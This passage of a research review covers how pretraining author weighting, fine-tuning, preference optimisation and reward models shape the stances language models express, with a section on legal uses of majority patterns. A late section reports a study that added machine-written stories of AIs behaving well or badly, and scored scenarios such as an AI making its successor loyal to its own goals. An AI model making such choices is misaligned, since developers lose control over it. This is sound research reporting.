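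In most simulated surveys, the model answers as one person at a time and the researcher adds up the answers. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested this with GPT-4o, 100 personas and 100 OpinionQA questions. They repeated a sample of the prompts 50 times, and the model gave the same answer every time for 57% of the persona-question pairs. The combined answers had a total variation distance of 0.46 from Pew's results, and modelling the personas on Pew's respondents didn't help. When they instead asked the model what percentage of the public would give each answer, the distance fell to 0.22.

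This lack of variety distorts a post-stratified average. If every simulated member of a group gives the group's most common answer, everyone in A says yes and everyone in B says no. The estimated share of people who say yes is then just A's share of the population.

| A's share of the population | True yes-rate | Estimate if all members give their group's majority answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
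| 30% | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.26 | 0.10 |

The errors cancel when the groups are equally large, so a test on a balanced population could miss the problem completely.

Post-training seems to be a large part of the cause. Jang and colleagues told models to draw answers at random from a stated distribution and measured how far the results were from it. For the open model OLMo-2, the distance rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after preference optimisation and 0.44 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The base model wasn't a very reliable sampler either, and the comparisons of base and post-trained versions used fairly small models.

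Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, compared the two ways of asking when predictions are made separately for each group, as post-stratification requires. They divided Americans into 20 groups by ideology, gender and race, and had GPT-4o-mini predict each group's answers to 84 questions from a large national survey. Asking for the group's distribution gave a better prediction than simulating 20 individuals in 77% of the 1,680 pairings of group and question. The simulated individuals' answers were again far too alike, with a standard deviation on average 0.42 below the real one, whereas the directly predicted distributions were slightly too spread out, by 0.04.

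A simulation can also get each question's percentages right but miss how real people combine opinions. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measure how far each real respondent's full set of answers is from the nearest simulated set. They compare the 95th percentile of these distances with the same figure between real respondents, so a score of 1 means that the simulation covers people as well as a second human sample would, and higher scores mean worse coverage. On the World Values Survey, six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. A method that drew each answer independently from the real percentages, ignoring any link between a person's opinions, scored 1.16. Stronger models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes came close to that score or beat it, but none beat a simple statistical model that also used the correlations between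 questions, which scored 1.04. Both of these methods used the real answers, which the language models did not have, so their scores are more useful as reference points than as competing results.

An average can be accurate despite this failure because it needs only the right percentages. In Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, simulated Singaporeans gave moderately accurate averages but varied too little. Not dividing the population into groups at all may even work better. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025), the set-ups that most often beat a human comparison sample used little or no demographic information. For now, a pollster who has real survey data for each group should use it, and one who doesn't has to rely on group predictions that are often poor.

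### People who write nothing

Equal author weighting counts each author once and everyone else zero times. Suppose one adult in five has written something in the corpus. Of these, 60% would answer yes to some question, compared with 30% of the rest. Among all adults the rate is

0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.36

An ideal model that weights authors equally gives 0.60. There is no reason to expect a better answer from a different exponent for volume, because people missing from the training text have no text to weight.

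Post-stratification can correct part of this. If the authors are younger than the population, the pollster can give older authors more weight. But this works only if authors and non-authors of the same age, sex and education would answer alike, and people who publish opinions may well have stronger ones. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) explains that demographic weighting removes only bias due to the weighting variables, and differences within each demographic group remain. Weighting also cannot correct for a group with no records. *PoSSUM* (2025), a method for polling social-media users with language models, uses a statistical model to estimate the answers of such groups and warns that selection effects probably remain in its samples.

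In *Language Models Trained on Media Diets Can Predict Public Opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) trained language models further on news articles or on television and radio content, then compared the models' predictions with national surveys on COVID-19 and consumer confidence. The predictions were more accurate for people who followed the media closely, which gives some reason to think that models predict opinions less accurately for people who have little contact with the training text. But the study concerns what people read and watch, and nobody seems to have directly measured how well models predict the opinions of people who publish nothing.

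People who don't write can still affect a model through what others write about them. Pollsters publish the answers of people who would never have written them down, and a model may learn those percentages from a news report. Gong and colleagues can't rule out that this helped in their test, because their survey came out seven months before the model's training data ended. If so, a model that states accurate percentages may have learned them from a properly sampled poll. Although one well-made poll takes up very few tokens, a model can then learn more about the public from it than from any reweighting of the web.

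### Majority patterns as legal evidence

Courts also need to know what most people do, expect or mean. In trademark cases, for example, they may have to decide whether the public now uses a brand name for a whole kind of product. In a 2024 US case about an insurance policy, Judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping", though the decision did not depend on the answer. *Majoritarian Signals* (Hacohen and Elkin-Koren, 2026) proposes making such evidence systematic. Generative models tend to reproduce the most common patterns in their training data. The paper argues that this tendency, which legal scholars have usually treated as a bias, can help courts apply vague standards that depend on common usage or belief.

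Hacohen and Elkin-Koren illustrate this by describing an image generator trained on 10,000 pictures that each showed either two or ten circles. It could produce other numbers of circles, but strongly favoured two and ten. They want models to complement the dictionaries, surveys and expert witnesses that courts already rely on, all of which have faults. They don't claim that such patterns in a model's output settle a case.

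Text frequency is most useful as evidence of public opinion when the standard is the ordinary meaning of a word, since a corpus records how people use words. Even then, the result depends on how authors are weighted. Suppose a company has published 900 pages that use its trademark as a brand name, and 600 customers have each written one page of the same length that uses it for any product of the kind. By volume, 60% of the text treats the word as a brand. Counting authors equally, 600 out of 601 use it generically. The second figure is much better evidence of what the public means by the word, so weighting authors equally would improve this kind of evidence. It would also make it harder for a company to change the result by publishing more pages, unless it published them under many names.

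The case is much weaker for what people do. In negligence law, a court may consider which precautions people commonly take, but the most common ones may hardly appear in text because of reporting bias. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren acknowledge this and also warn that models rely mostly on English text and often on outdated material. In 2022, one image generator showed women in 3% of its pictures of judges, when more than a third of US judges were women.

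Post-training adds further distortions to a chatbot's answers. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren cite the legal scholar Jonathan Choi, who found that post-training can substantially change a model's predictions, that models with similar training data can give different answers, and that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can produce a very different answer. They rely on the trial as a safeguard, because the opposing side could demand a hearing on reliability and learn which model and prompts produced the result, how often the method errs, and whether anyone selected the favourable runs. James Grimmelmann and two colleagues criticise judges' use of chatbots to interpret texts but have no similar objection to litigants using them, because the trial then checks the output. A model's answer can therefore serve as a lead, but a survey of consumers is more direct evidence of what consumers think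 and has a known population.

Legal standards, like polls, refer to different populations. A trademark case concerns the consumers of a product, a patent case concerns people with ordinary skill in a field at the time of an invention, and an election poll concerns likely voters. The same engineer may count fully in a patent case and not at all in a trademark case. The right weights depend on the population a prediction is about, so no single weighting of a corpus can suit every prediction. Equal author weighting fits questions about authors, such as how the average blogger uses a word, but few courts or pollsters ask those.

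## How post-training sets the views a model expresses

Weighting authors equally matters most for a model's default answers, but developers also shape those answers in post-training. If a few hundred thousand post-training examples can override trillions of tokens of pretraining, then reweighting authors would take a lot of work and post-training would remove its effect, so developers might as well keep weighting authors by how much they wrote.

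### Selecting one manner of answering

Given the line "Should we stop immigration?", a base model may continue with a campaign speech, an angry forum comment, nine more survey questions or a professor's even-handed summary, because the corpus contains all of these. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) narrows this range by training the model, with the same loss as in pretraining, on example answers that address the user, stick to the question and keep a certain tone. The model can already write this way, so SFT mostly makes this style more probable after any prompt.

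Bayes' rule, which updated the author weights in the earlier mixture, shows how few examples this might take. Suppose the base model gives a 10% probability to answering like a polite assistant who avoids taking sides and 90% to all other ways of answering. If each example answer is twice as likely to come from such an assistant as from the alternatives, an ideal learner doubles the odds with every example. Ten examples turn odds of 1:9 into about 114:1. In the earlier case of groups A and B, equal author weighting multiplied B's odds by nine, and three or four examples of this strength would cancel that increase. Gradient descent learns much more slowly than an ideal learner, but developers have far more than ten examples.

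By the same calculation, fine-tuning can leave some of a model's views unchanged. An assistant who favours immigration and one who opposes it are equally likely to write a given answer about recipes or spreadsheets, so training on such answers doesn't change the odds that pretraining set between the two assistants.

Researchers call a broader version of this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis. As *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) quotes it, a model learns its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, and later training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Supporters point out that developers can adapt a base model using little data, changing few parameters, or doing no further training. Critics reply that performance on many tasks keeps improving until the model has had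 a great deal of fine-tuning. *Represented but misread* (2026) adds that in some models post-training reduced the information available at the point where the model answers, even though its internal representation of the text still contained it. But a stance on immigration is neither knowledge nor a format, so the hypothesis doesn't settle where a model's stances come from.

### Two fine-tuning datasets, two sets of stances

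In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the stances that models expressed during post-training. They drew 550 questions from prompts that people in 75 countries had written, with 50 questions on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. At intervals during training, each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications and found 92% agreement with their own judgement.

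Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned four base models, two from the Llama-3 family and two from Qwen-3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used two datasets. WildChat consists of real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, and Alpaca consists of instructions and answers that a language model generated from 175 human-written examples. In the smallest Llama model, WildChat raised the average probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. Alpaca raised it by only 0.01 but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts matched the stances in the datasets. Among the examples relevant to the study's topics, the researchers classified 72.3% of WildChat's as neutral and 67% of Alpaca's as supportive.

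The shift towards neutral answers took about 9% of the training run, or roughly 70,000 conversations. With a limit of 2,048 tokens each, these conversations contain at most about 140 million tokens, a hundred-thousandth of the 15.1 trillion used in K2-Horizon's pretraining. This is the paper's strongest figure in favor of leaving pretraining weights alone.

In a sample of 500 "neutral" WildChat examples, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions, so much of what the models learned may have been reluctance to answer. WildChat's users didn't choose that stance either, because they wrote only the prompts and GPT-3.5 wrote the answers. Giving every user equal weight would therefore probably have changed the stances very little. Both datasets were made mainly to teach models to follow instructions, and the stances in them were incidental.

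### When preference optimisation changes a stance

Bhatia and colleagues then took the fine-tuned models through preference optimisation, using three methods:

- **PPO** (proximal policy optimisation) trains the language model to earn high scores from a reward model, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point.
- **DPO** (direct preference optimisation) has no separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model.
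- **SimPO** (simple preference optimisation) also drops the frozen copy. Its training signal fades once the preferred answer is ahead by a set margin.

They report minimal changes in stance with two standard public datasets, but "minimal" understates some of their figures. On one dataset, support for action on climate change rose by 0.20 under PPO and 0.27 under SimPO, but only 0.01 under DPO. On abortion, support rose by 0.05 to 0.11.

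They attribute this to the datasets, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually take much the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. This agrees with Halpern and colleagues' idealised formula, in which answers with equal reward scores keep their old odds relative to each other.

To test this, Bhatia and colleagues had another model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They trained one set of models to prefer the supporting answers and another set to prefer the opposing ones. The table shows how much the probability of the preferred stance changed in the smallest Llama model, after fine-tuning on WildChat.

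| Topic and preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immigration, support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration, oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion, support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion, oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |

DPO can therefore change a stance drastically when the preference data clearly favour one side. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that it moves a model only part of the way towards a stance that fine-tuning had made unlikely. The immigration results fit this, but on abortion the opposing stance gained 0.90. The researchers attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty for moving away from the starting model, and found larger changes when they weakened the penalty. PPO may have more effect than the table suggests, because the paper also lists a rise of 0.37 in opposition to immigration under PPO for models fine-tuned on Alpaca. But the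 changes it lists there are identical for a Llama and a Qwen model, so at least one set of figures is probably a mistake.

A result from a commercial model also points to supervised fine-tuning. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), an interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and fine-tuning together, rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team had expected otherwise and warned against assuming that the result holds for other model families.

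Neither result separates the effects of fine-tuning from those of pretraining. Bhatia and colleagues compared the same base models after different fine-tuning, which shows that fine-tuning can change the stance a model expresses. They say that values may also enter during pretraining, but leave that question to later work. To test whether the weight given to each author in pretraining still affects a model's views after fine-tuning, researchers would have to vary those weights in the pretraining corpus and then fine-tune every resulting model on the same examples.

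### Mixing two groups' opinions

A developer could instead balance opinions in post-training. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how a given mix of opinions affects a model. They took questions from OpinionQA, Santurkar and colleagues' collection of Pew survey questions, and compared three pairs of groups: Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with at most a high-school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. For each pair, they kept the questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale, which left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

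They reworded half of these questions in 25 ways each to make training examples, and kept the other half out of training. The target in every example was one group's most common answer. For each pair of groups, they made eleven datasets, in which the first group's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%.

Each of three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B) went through five training paths: SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO, SFT followed by GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a form of reinforcement learning, the model wrote eight answers to a prompt and received a reward for those that matched a target. The probability that the target came from the first group was equal to that group's share of the data. In the main experiment, the stages before the last one used balanced data.

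The agreement score compares how often a model sides with each group. If its answer matches the first group's most common answer on n₁ questions and the second group's on n₂, the score is

n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

An agreement score of 0.5 means the model sides with the two groups equally often. The amplification score is the agreement score minus the larger group's share of the data. Suppose Democrats supply 70% of the answers, and the trained model sides with them on 85 questions and with Republicans on 15. Agreement is 0.85 and amplification is 0.15, or 15 points. If the model had sided with Democrats on 60 questions and Republicans on 40, amplification would have been −10 points.

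The models usually favored the majority group more strongly than their training data did. When 60% of the answers were Democratic, Llama-3.1-8B reached an agreement score of 0.72 after SFT and 0.75 after SFT and DPO. When graduates supplied 80% of the answers, agreement with them reached 0.97 after SFT alone. Average amplification on the questions covered in training was positive in 44 of the 45 combinations of three models, three pairs of groups and five paths.

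Part of this amplification comes from counting only a model's most probable answer, since even a model that learned a 70:30 split perfectly would give the majority answer to every question. Liu and colleagues also calculated scores from the full probabilities. Amplification persisted but was smaller on every path, and it dropped most under SFT. The ranking of the training methods may therefore depend on whether a system samples its answers or always gives the most probable one.

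On the questions left out of training, agreement still moved towards the larger group. Most of the change came as a group's share rose from 30% to 70%, after which agreement levelled off. The majority in the model's answers was usually smaller than the majority in the data. Amplification also largely disappeared when models wrote out their reasoning before answering, although agreement still rose with a group's share. Many current systems reason before they answer, so the results for direct answers may overstate the effect in practice.

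A model can have an agreement score of 0.5 without being balanced on any single question. Liu and colleagues measured confidence on a scale from 0, where all options are equally probable, to 1, where one option has all the probability. After training on balanced data, confidence was below 0.25 with SFT alone but above 0.9 with SFT, then DPO, then GRPO. The model trained with SFT alone is close to undecided throughout, while the model trained with all three firmly takes the Democratic side on about half of the questions and the Republican side on the rest, which few people would call neutral.

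### Restoring parity

A developer who finds that a model favours one group may try to correct it with balanced data. To see whether this works, Liu and colleagues made eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B that ranged from always siding with Republicans to almost always siding with Democrats. They then trained each version further on all eleven data mixes.

A second round of SFT restored parity in every version, with a mix of answers between 40% and 60% Democratic. With DPO, the models kept much more of their original preference. Balanced data left them close to where they had started, and the most partisan ones returned to parity only when a clear majority of the new answers came from the other party. On the paths with both DPO and GRPO, some models didn't reach parity even when all the new answers came from the other party.

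The table combines the amplification results with the same test of parity on all three models. The averages are over models and pairs of groups. Amplification could average at most 25 points across the mixes.

| Training path | Average amplification on covered questions (points) | Partisan starting points that no mix returned to parity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 15.4 | 0 of 33 |
| SFT, then DPO | 16.5 | at most 6 of 33 |
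| SFT, then GRPO | 8.9 | at most 6 of 33 |
| SFT, DPO, then GRPO | 4.4 | 17 of 33 |
| SFT, GRPO, then DPO | 12.9 | 10 of 33 |

The training path that amplified existing preferences least also failed most often to undo them. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes a model so confident that its eight attempts at an answer are nearly all the same. GRPO learns from differences in reward between those attempts, so it then has little to learn from, whether the new data would strengthen or reverse the old preference.

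Even when a model agrees about equally with both parties, its training history can matter. Liu and colleagues told models to ignore their instructions and give the answer of the party they agreed with less. This changed 58% of the answers that had matched the favoured party among Llama models that had been neutral after each of two training stages, but 5% to 7% among those that had first preferred one party and then reached parity. A measurement of the finished models' opinions would hardly distinguish the two groups.

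Training on equal or proportional shares of each view doesn't guarantee that the model will express them in the same shares. If 60% of a population supports one party and a developer matches that share exactly in the training examples, supervised fine-tuning may produce a model that sides with the party on more than 70% of the questions. If the developer gives each party half of the examples, the result depends on the training method and on what the model learned before. Equal author weighting gives even less control, because it fixes each writer's share of the text but not each opinion's share, which depends on what those writers happened to say.

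Training examples that express no opinions can still pass on views. Liu and colleagues had pairs of models with opposite preferences answer 5,000 questions from each of three tests, on common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics, then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models inherited a slight preference. The average gaps in agreement between them were 1.5 to 5.6 points on covered questions, compared with about 63 points between the original models. In a follow-up post, the team at Google DeepMind reported that filtering examples of unwanted behaviour out of fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly.

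### How far the results extend

Liu and colleagues used models that are small by current standards, asked only multiple-choice questions, and compared only two groups at a time. Using each group's most common answer also exaggerates some disagreements. If 51% of one party and 49% of the other support a policy, the two parties have opposite answers in the training data.

The most serious doubt is whether the models learned opinions at all. In training, they answered with the number of an option. When Liu and colleagues later reversed the order of the options, more Democratic training data made the models agree less with Democrats in most cases. The models had apparently learned to choose certain numbers, regardless of the options' content. Rewording the question while keeping the order made little difference. Instruction-tuned models without this training were also sensitive to the order of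 options, so the problem isn't unique to the experiment. The results are therefore better evidence of how training methods transform proportions in the data than of how a model forms a view on immigration. The free-form answers in Bhatia and colleagues' study don't have this weakness, but the study's controlled preference data favoured one side completely, with no intermediate mixes.

The experiment also couldn't measure the base models' views, so any leaning from pretraining could have gone unnoticed. Before fine-tuning, all three models chose the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions in every set, apparently because they hadn't learned the answer format. Liu and colleagues rightly don't interpret these answers as opinions.

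## What pretraining still contributes to those views

A leaning that researchers can't measure in a base model may still affect the finished assistant. Reward training adjusts the probabilities a model already gives its answers, so two models that start with different probabilities can stay different after identical post-training.

### How base odds carry through

In reward training, a model earns a score r(y) for giving answer y and pays a penalty for moving away from its starting point. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, set out the usual objective, which for a single prompt is the average reward minus the penalty:

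Σ π(y) r(y) − (1/β) Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_base(y))

Here π_base(y) is the starting model's probability of answer y, π(y) is the trained model's, and a larger β means a weaker penalty. The second sum is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. Rearranging the terms gives

(1/β) log Z − (1/β) Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π*(y))

with

π*(y) = π_base(y) · exp(βr(y)) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities π*(y) add up to one. Training can't change the first term, and the remaining sum is another Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it is smallest when π equals π*. The best model is therefore π*, which is the formula that Halpern and colleagues use. Dividing π*("yes") by π*("no") removes Z:

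odds after = odds before · exp(β(r("yes") − r("no")))

The reward multiplies a model's starting odds by the same factor, whatever those odds are. In the earlier corpus of two groups, a volume-weighted model gave "yes" a probability of 0.74 and an equal-weighted one gave it 0.50. A reward that triples the odds of "no" lowers the probability of "yes" to 0.49 in the first model and 0.25 in the second, so the gap between them is still about 0.24.

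| Factor on the odds of "no" | "Yes" from 0.74 | "Yes" from 0.50 | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

With a factor of 2, a system that always picks the more probable answer would output "yes" after volume weighting and "no" after equal weighting. But with a factor of 100, almost everyone gets "no" from either model.

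The factor is likely to be close to 1 on contested questions. If half the raters prefer "yes" and half prefer "no", a reward model trained on their pooled comparisons scores the two answers about equally, and the base odds barely change. The factor is also close to 1 if the raters never compare opposing stances, which is how Bhatia and colleagues explained the small effect of standard preference data.

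The formula describes an optimum that real training may not reach. If supervised fine-tuning has already brought both models to the same probability of "yes", no difference remains for later training to preserve. The argument also depends on the base model's leanings coming from its corpus.

### Do models lean the way their corpora do?

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) looked for that link in OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three families of open models with separate training corpora. They sampled about 500,000 documents from OLMo 3's main pretraining corpus and roughly 200,000 from each of the other datasets, leaving out code and mathematics. Two language models labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. On average, 5.4% of the pretraining documents and 2.5% of the post-training documents were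 left- or right-leaning.

They also measured stances on eight policy issues, such as migration, social welfare and environmental protection. If S documents support a policy and O oppose it, the dataset's stance is (S − O)/(S + O). To measure the models' stances, they took 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, put each one into 72 prompts, and sampled 30 answers to each prompt. The last column of the table gives the correlation between the stances of a dataset and those of the model trained on it.

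| Dataset | Model | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one | Correlation over eight issues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dolma 3 (pretraining) | OLMo 3 base | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 (mid-training) | OLMo 3 base | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb (pretraining) | Falcon 2 | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile (pretraining) | Pythia | 2.55 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning data | OLMo 3 after fine-tuning | 6.28 | 0.96 |
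| Preference data | OLMo 3 after DPO | 4.46 | 0.93 |

With one more version of OLMo 3 included, the average correlation is 0.88. OLMo 3's base model already leans the same way as its post-trained versions on every issue, and Ceron and colleagues conclude that pretraining establishes the agreement between data and model. Their classifier misses left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so it probably didn't create the left-leaning majority. They also counted news outlets by political leaning in the three corpora where they could, and the results leaned left in all three.

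The correlations are weaker evidence than they look because each rests on only eight data points. Falcon 2's 0.88 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98, and Pythia's 0.66 isn't significantly different from zero. Base models also answer such questions badly. Pythia had no statistically significant stance on four of the eight issues, and Falcon 2 and OLMo 3's base model each had none on two.

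A bigger problem is that the pretraining corpora correlate with each other at 0.96 on average. At that level, a model that correlates at 0.92 with its own corpus must correlate at 0.77 or more with a corpus it never trained on. The correlations would therefore be high even if each model's stances came from something that all these texts share. The post-training data also contain similar stances, so we can't tell from a model's agreement with both kinds of data which stage a stance came from.

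Correlation also doesn't measure how strong a model's partisan lean is. A model that is twice as partisan as its corpus on every issue correlates perfectly with it, and so does one that is half as partisan. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their results are associative and don't establish that altering the data would shift a model's behaviour in proportion.

For equal author weighting, the main limitation is that Ceron and colleagues counted documents, not people. Suppose 50 people wrote 250 left-leaning documents and 100 people wrote 100 right-leaning ones, all of equal length. The left leads by 2.5 to 1 when text is weighted by volume, but the right leads by 2 to 1 when each author counts equally. If 250 people had written the left-leaning documents and 20 the right-leaning ones, equal weighting would instead increase the left's lead to 12.5 to 1. The published ratios are compatible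 with either case. Ceron and colleagues don't recommend balancing the data anyway, because giving every opinion an equal chance could mean including defences of Nazism.

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) has more data points and compares the corpus with an alternative, public opinion. It uses 32 US Supreme Court cases, for each of which at least 1,500 Americans had told pollsters whether they agreed with the Court. One was about whether states could ban religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. For each case, the researchers searched five corpora by keyword for relevant documents, and Llama-3-70B rated how strongly each document supported the decision. They then compared these ratings with the answers of eight models.

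Two post-trained versions of an earlier OLMo were the only models tested for which the exact pretraining corpus was available. Their answers correlated with that corpus at 0.57 and 0.63, significantly more than with the opinions of the public, Democrats or Republicans. Squaring those figures suggests that the corpus accounts for a third to two fifths of the variation between cases. This estimate is more believable than 0.88, and it agrees with the evidence from simulated surveys that models don't simply reproduce public opinion.

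These correlations still don't identify a cause. GPT-4o also agreed with three of the corpora significantly more than with any of these groups of people, although its own training data are secret. For Llama-3-70B, the correlation was 0.53 with a corpus similar to its own and 0.48 with Democrats, a difference that could easily be chance. Llama-3-70B was also used to rate the documents, even though it was one of the models being tested. When the researchers rated 80 documents themselves, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the model's.

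Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between models' answers and their post-training data, while Ceron and colleagues found correlations above 0.9. The two studies used different versions of OLMo and very different questions. General post-training data may contain hardly any documents about a particular court case, which would make a correlation hard to detect.

### Rewards with a leaning of their own

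Developers usually build the reward model from a pretrained language model, so the reward can reflect pretraining as well as the raters' judgments. A leaning from pretraining can then affect the assistant through both terms in the formula for reward training, the base model π_base(y) and the reward r(y).

Christian and colleagues examined ten leading open reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They used questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score each model gave to every token in its vocabulary. An earlier study involving several of the same researchers compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Llama to variants of "Freedom".

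To test this more broadly, they used a list of words that psychologists sort into agency (individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills") and communion (relationships, such as "love" and "friends"). Over 27 prompts about the best things, Llama reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma reward models did. Over 27 prompts about the worst things, both differences reversed. The differences are moderate, and both families rate communion words highly. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma, and between three and four communion words and two or three agency words for Llama.

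The prompts about the worst things help to distinguish favouring a value from representing it. A model that represents loyalty can recognise and describe it, and the word may come up in its answers to many kinds of moral question. A model that favours loyalty should rank the word high among the best things and low among the worst. Christian and colleagues repeated their test with the Moral Foundations Dictionary, which lists words for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The Gemma reward models ranked words for care higher than the Llama ones did among the best things and lower among the worst, as expected if they favoured care more. For loyalty, authority and sanctity, whichever family ranked the words higher among the best things also ranked them higher among the worst. That looks more like a difference in how readily the concepts come up than in how much the models favour them.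 For fairness, the families differed significantly only on the best things.

If a developer trains a model more often on the work of someone who writes about loyalty, the model should get better at representing what loyalty means to that person. It could do so without becoming more likely to recommend loyalty when a user asks for advice.

The difference between agency and communion began before reward training. Christian and colleagues found it in the probabilities that small Llama and Gemma models gave the same words, both in the pretrained versions and after instruction tuning. They also compared 21 pairs of Llama and Gemma models of many sizes. In every pair, Llama leaned towards "Freedom" and Gemma towards "Love", and the gap generally grew with model size.

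They then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings, to see whether preference data would remove the difference. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. When they trained on samples of different sizes from another dataset, larger samples left a smaller gap, and Llama and Gemma came close together at about 100,000 comparisons. Reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both after 100,000. In one pair of existing reward models, a large gap remained after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because their training method is designed to preserve the original model's ability to generate text.

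So raters' judgements can outweigh an inherited leaning, but this may take a lot of data, even on one broad dimension of value. However, the researchers started from instruction-tuned models and trained a small set of added parameters, which may have made the original leaning harder to remove. One-word answers are also very different from advice about immigration. Llama and Gemma differ in design and training method as well as in their text, so nobody can attribute "Freedom" or "Love" to particular authors.

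### Text written to change a model's values

Researchers have to change a corpus to find out whether it causes a model's leanings. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this with text about AI. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of mid-training. One version used ordinary text, and another used text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For two more, they added machine-written articles, stories and lectures in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves either well or badly. These documents made up about 1% of the training text.

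The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with two options. In one scenario, an AI designs its successor and can make it loyal to either the developers' goals or the AI's own. The researchers call the second kind of choice misaligned. They had written documents to match about two thirds of the questions and kept the rest, which came from textbooks, separate. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned option.

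| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training, with about two million example conversations and 270,000 comparisons. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about aligned AI. Post-training therefore didn't erase the difference, though it might have reduced it more if its safety examples had been about the same risks. Most of them dealt with harmful requests from users.

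Adding text about a behaviour doesn't always make a model favour it. After post-training, the model trained on added documents about misaligned AI chose the misaligned option less often than the ordinary model did. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more examples of bad behaviour may represent it more clearly, which makes it easier for post-training to discourage. If so, giving more weight to authors with a certain view could even help post-training suppress that view.

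In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tried to build an assistant's values into pretraining more directly. They wrote a constitution, a list of principles for the assistant, and had a language model write first-person comments on about 10% of the pretraining documents from the point of view of someone who holds those principles. The comments averaged 53 tokens and added only 0.55% to the training text. Each followed a special marker so the model could learn that a new speaker was starting. They then fine-tuned the model on 300,000 conversations in which the assistant spoke in the same way.

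They compared models trained on the comments throughout pretraining with models trained on them only at the end. With 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, the early version chose the risky option in moral dilemmas 19 percentage points less often than the late one, although the training didn't target the dilemmas. The early version also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the late version and the models without comments put learning and creativity first. With 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the early version's advantage on the dilemmas was only about 4 points. Late training worked at least as well as early training for resistance to prompts meant to trick a model into helping with something harmful.

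In a variation on the smaller model, Minder and colleagues put the comments in the third person or replaced them with summaries, and the model followed the constitution hardly better than one without comments. To favour the principles, the model had to learn to predict a speaker who holds them, not just a description of them, and to connect that speaker with the assistant. It improved on moral dilemmas only when fine-tuning used conversations in the matching style. With ordinary answers to the same prompts, the values from pretraining mostly didn't affect the assistant's choices.

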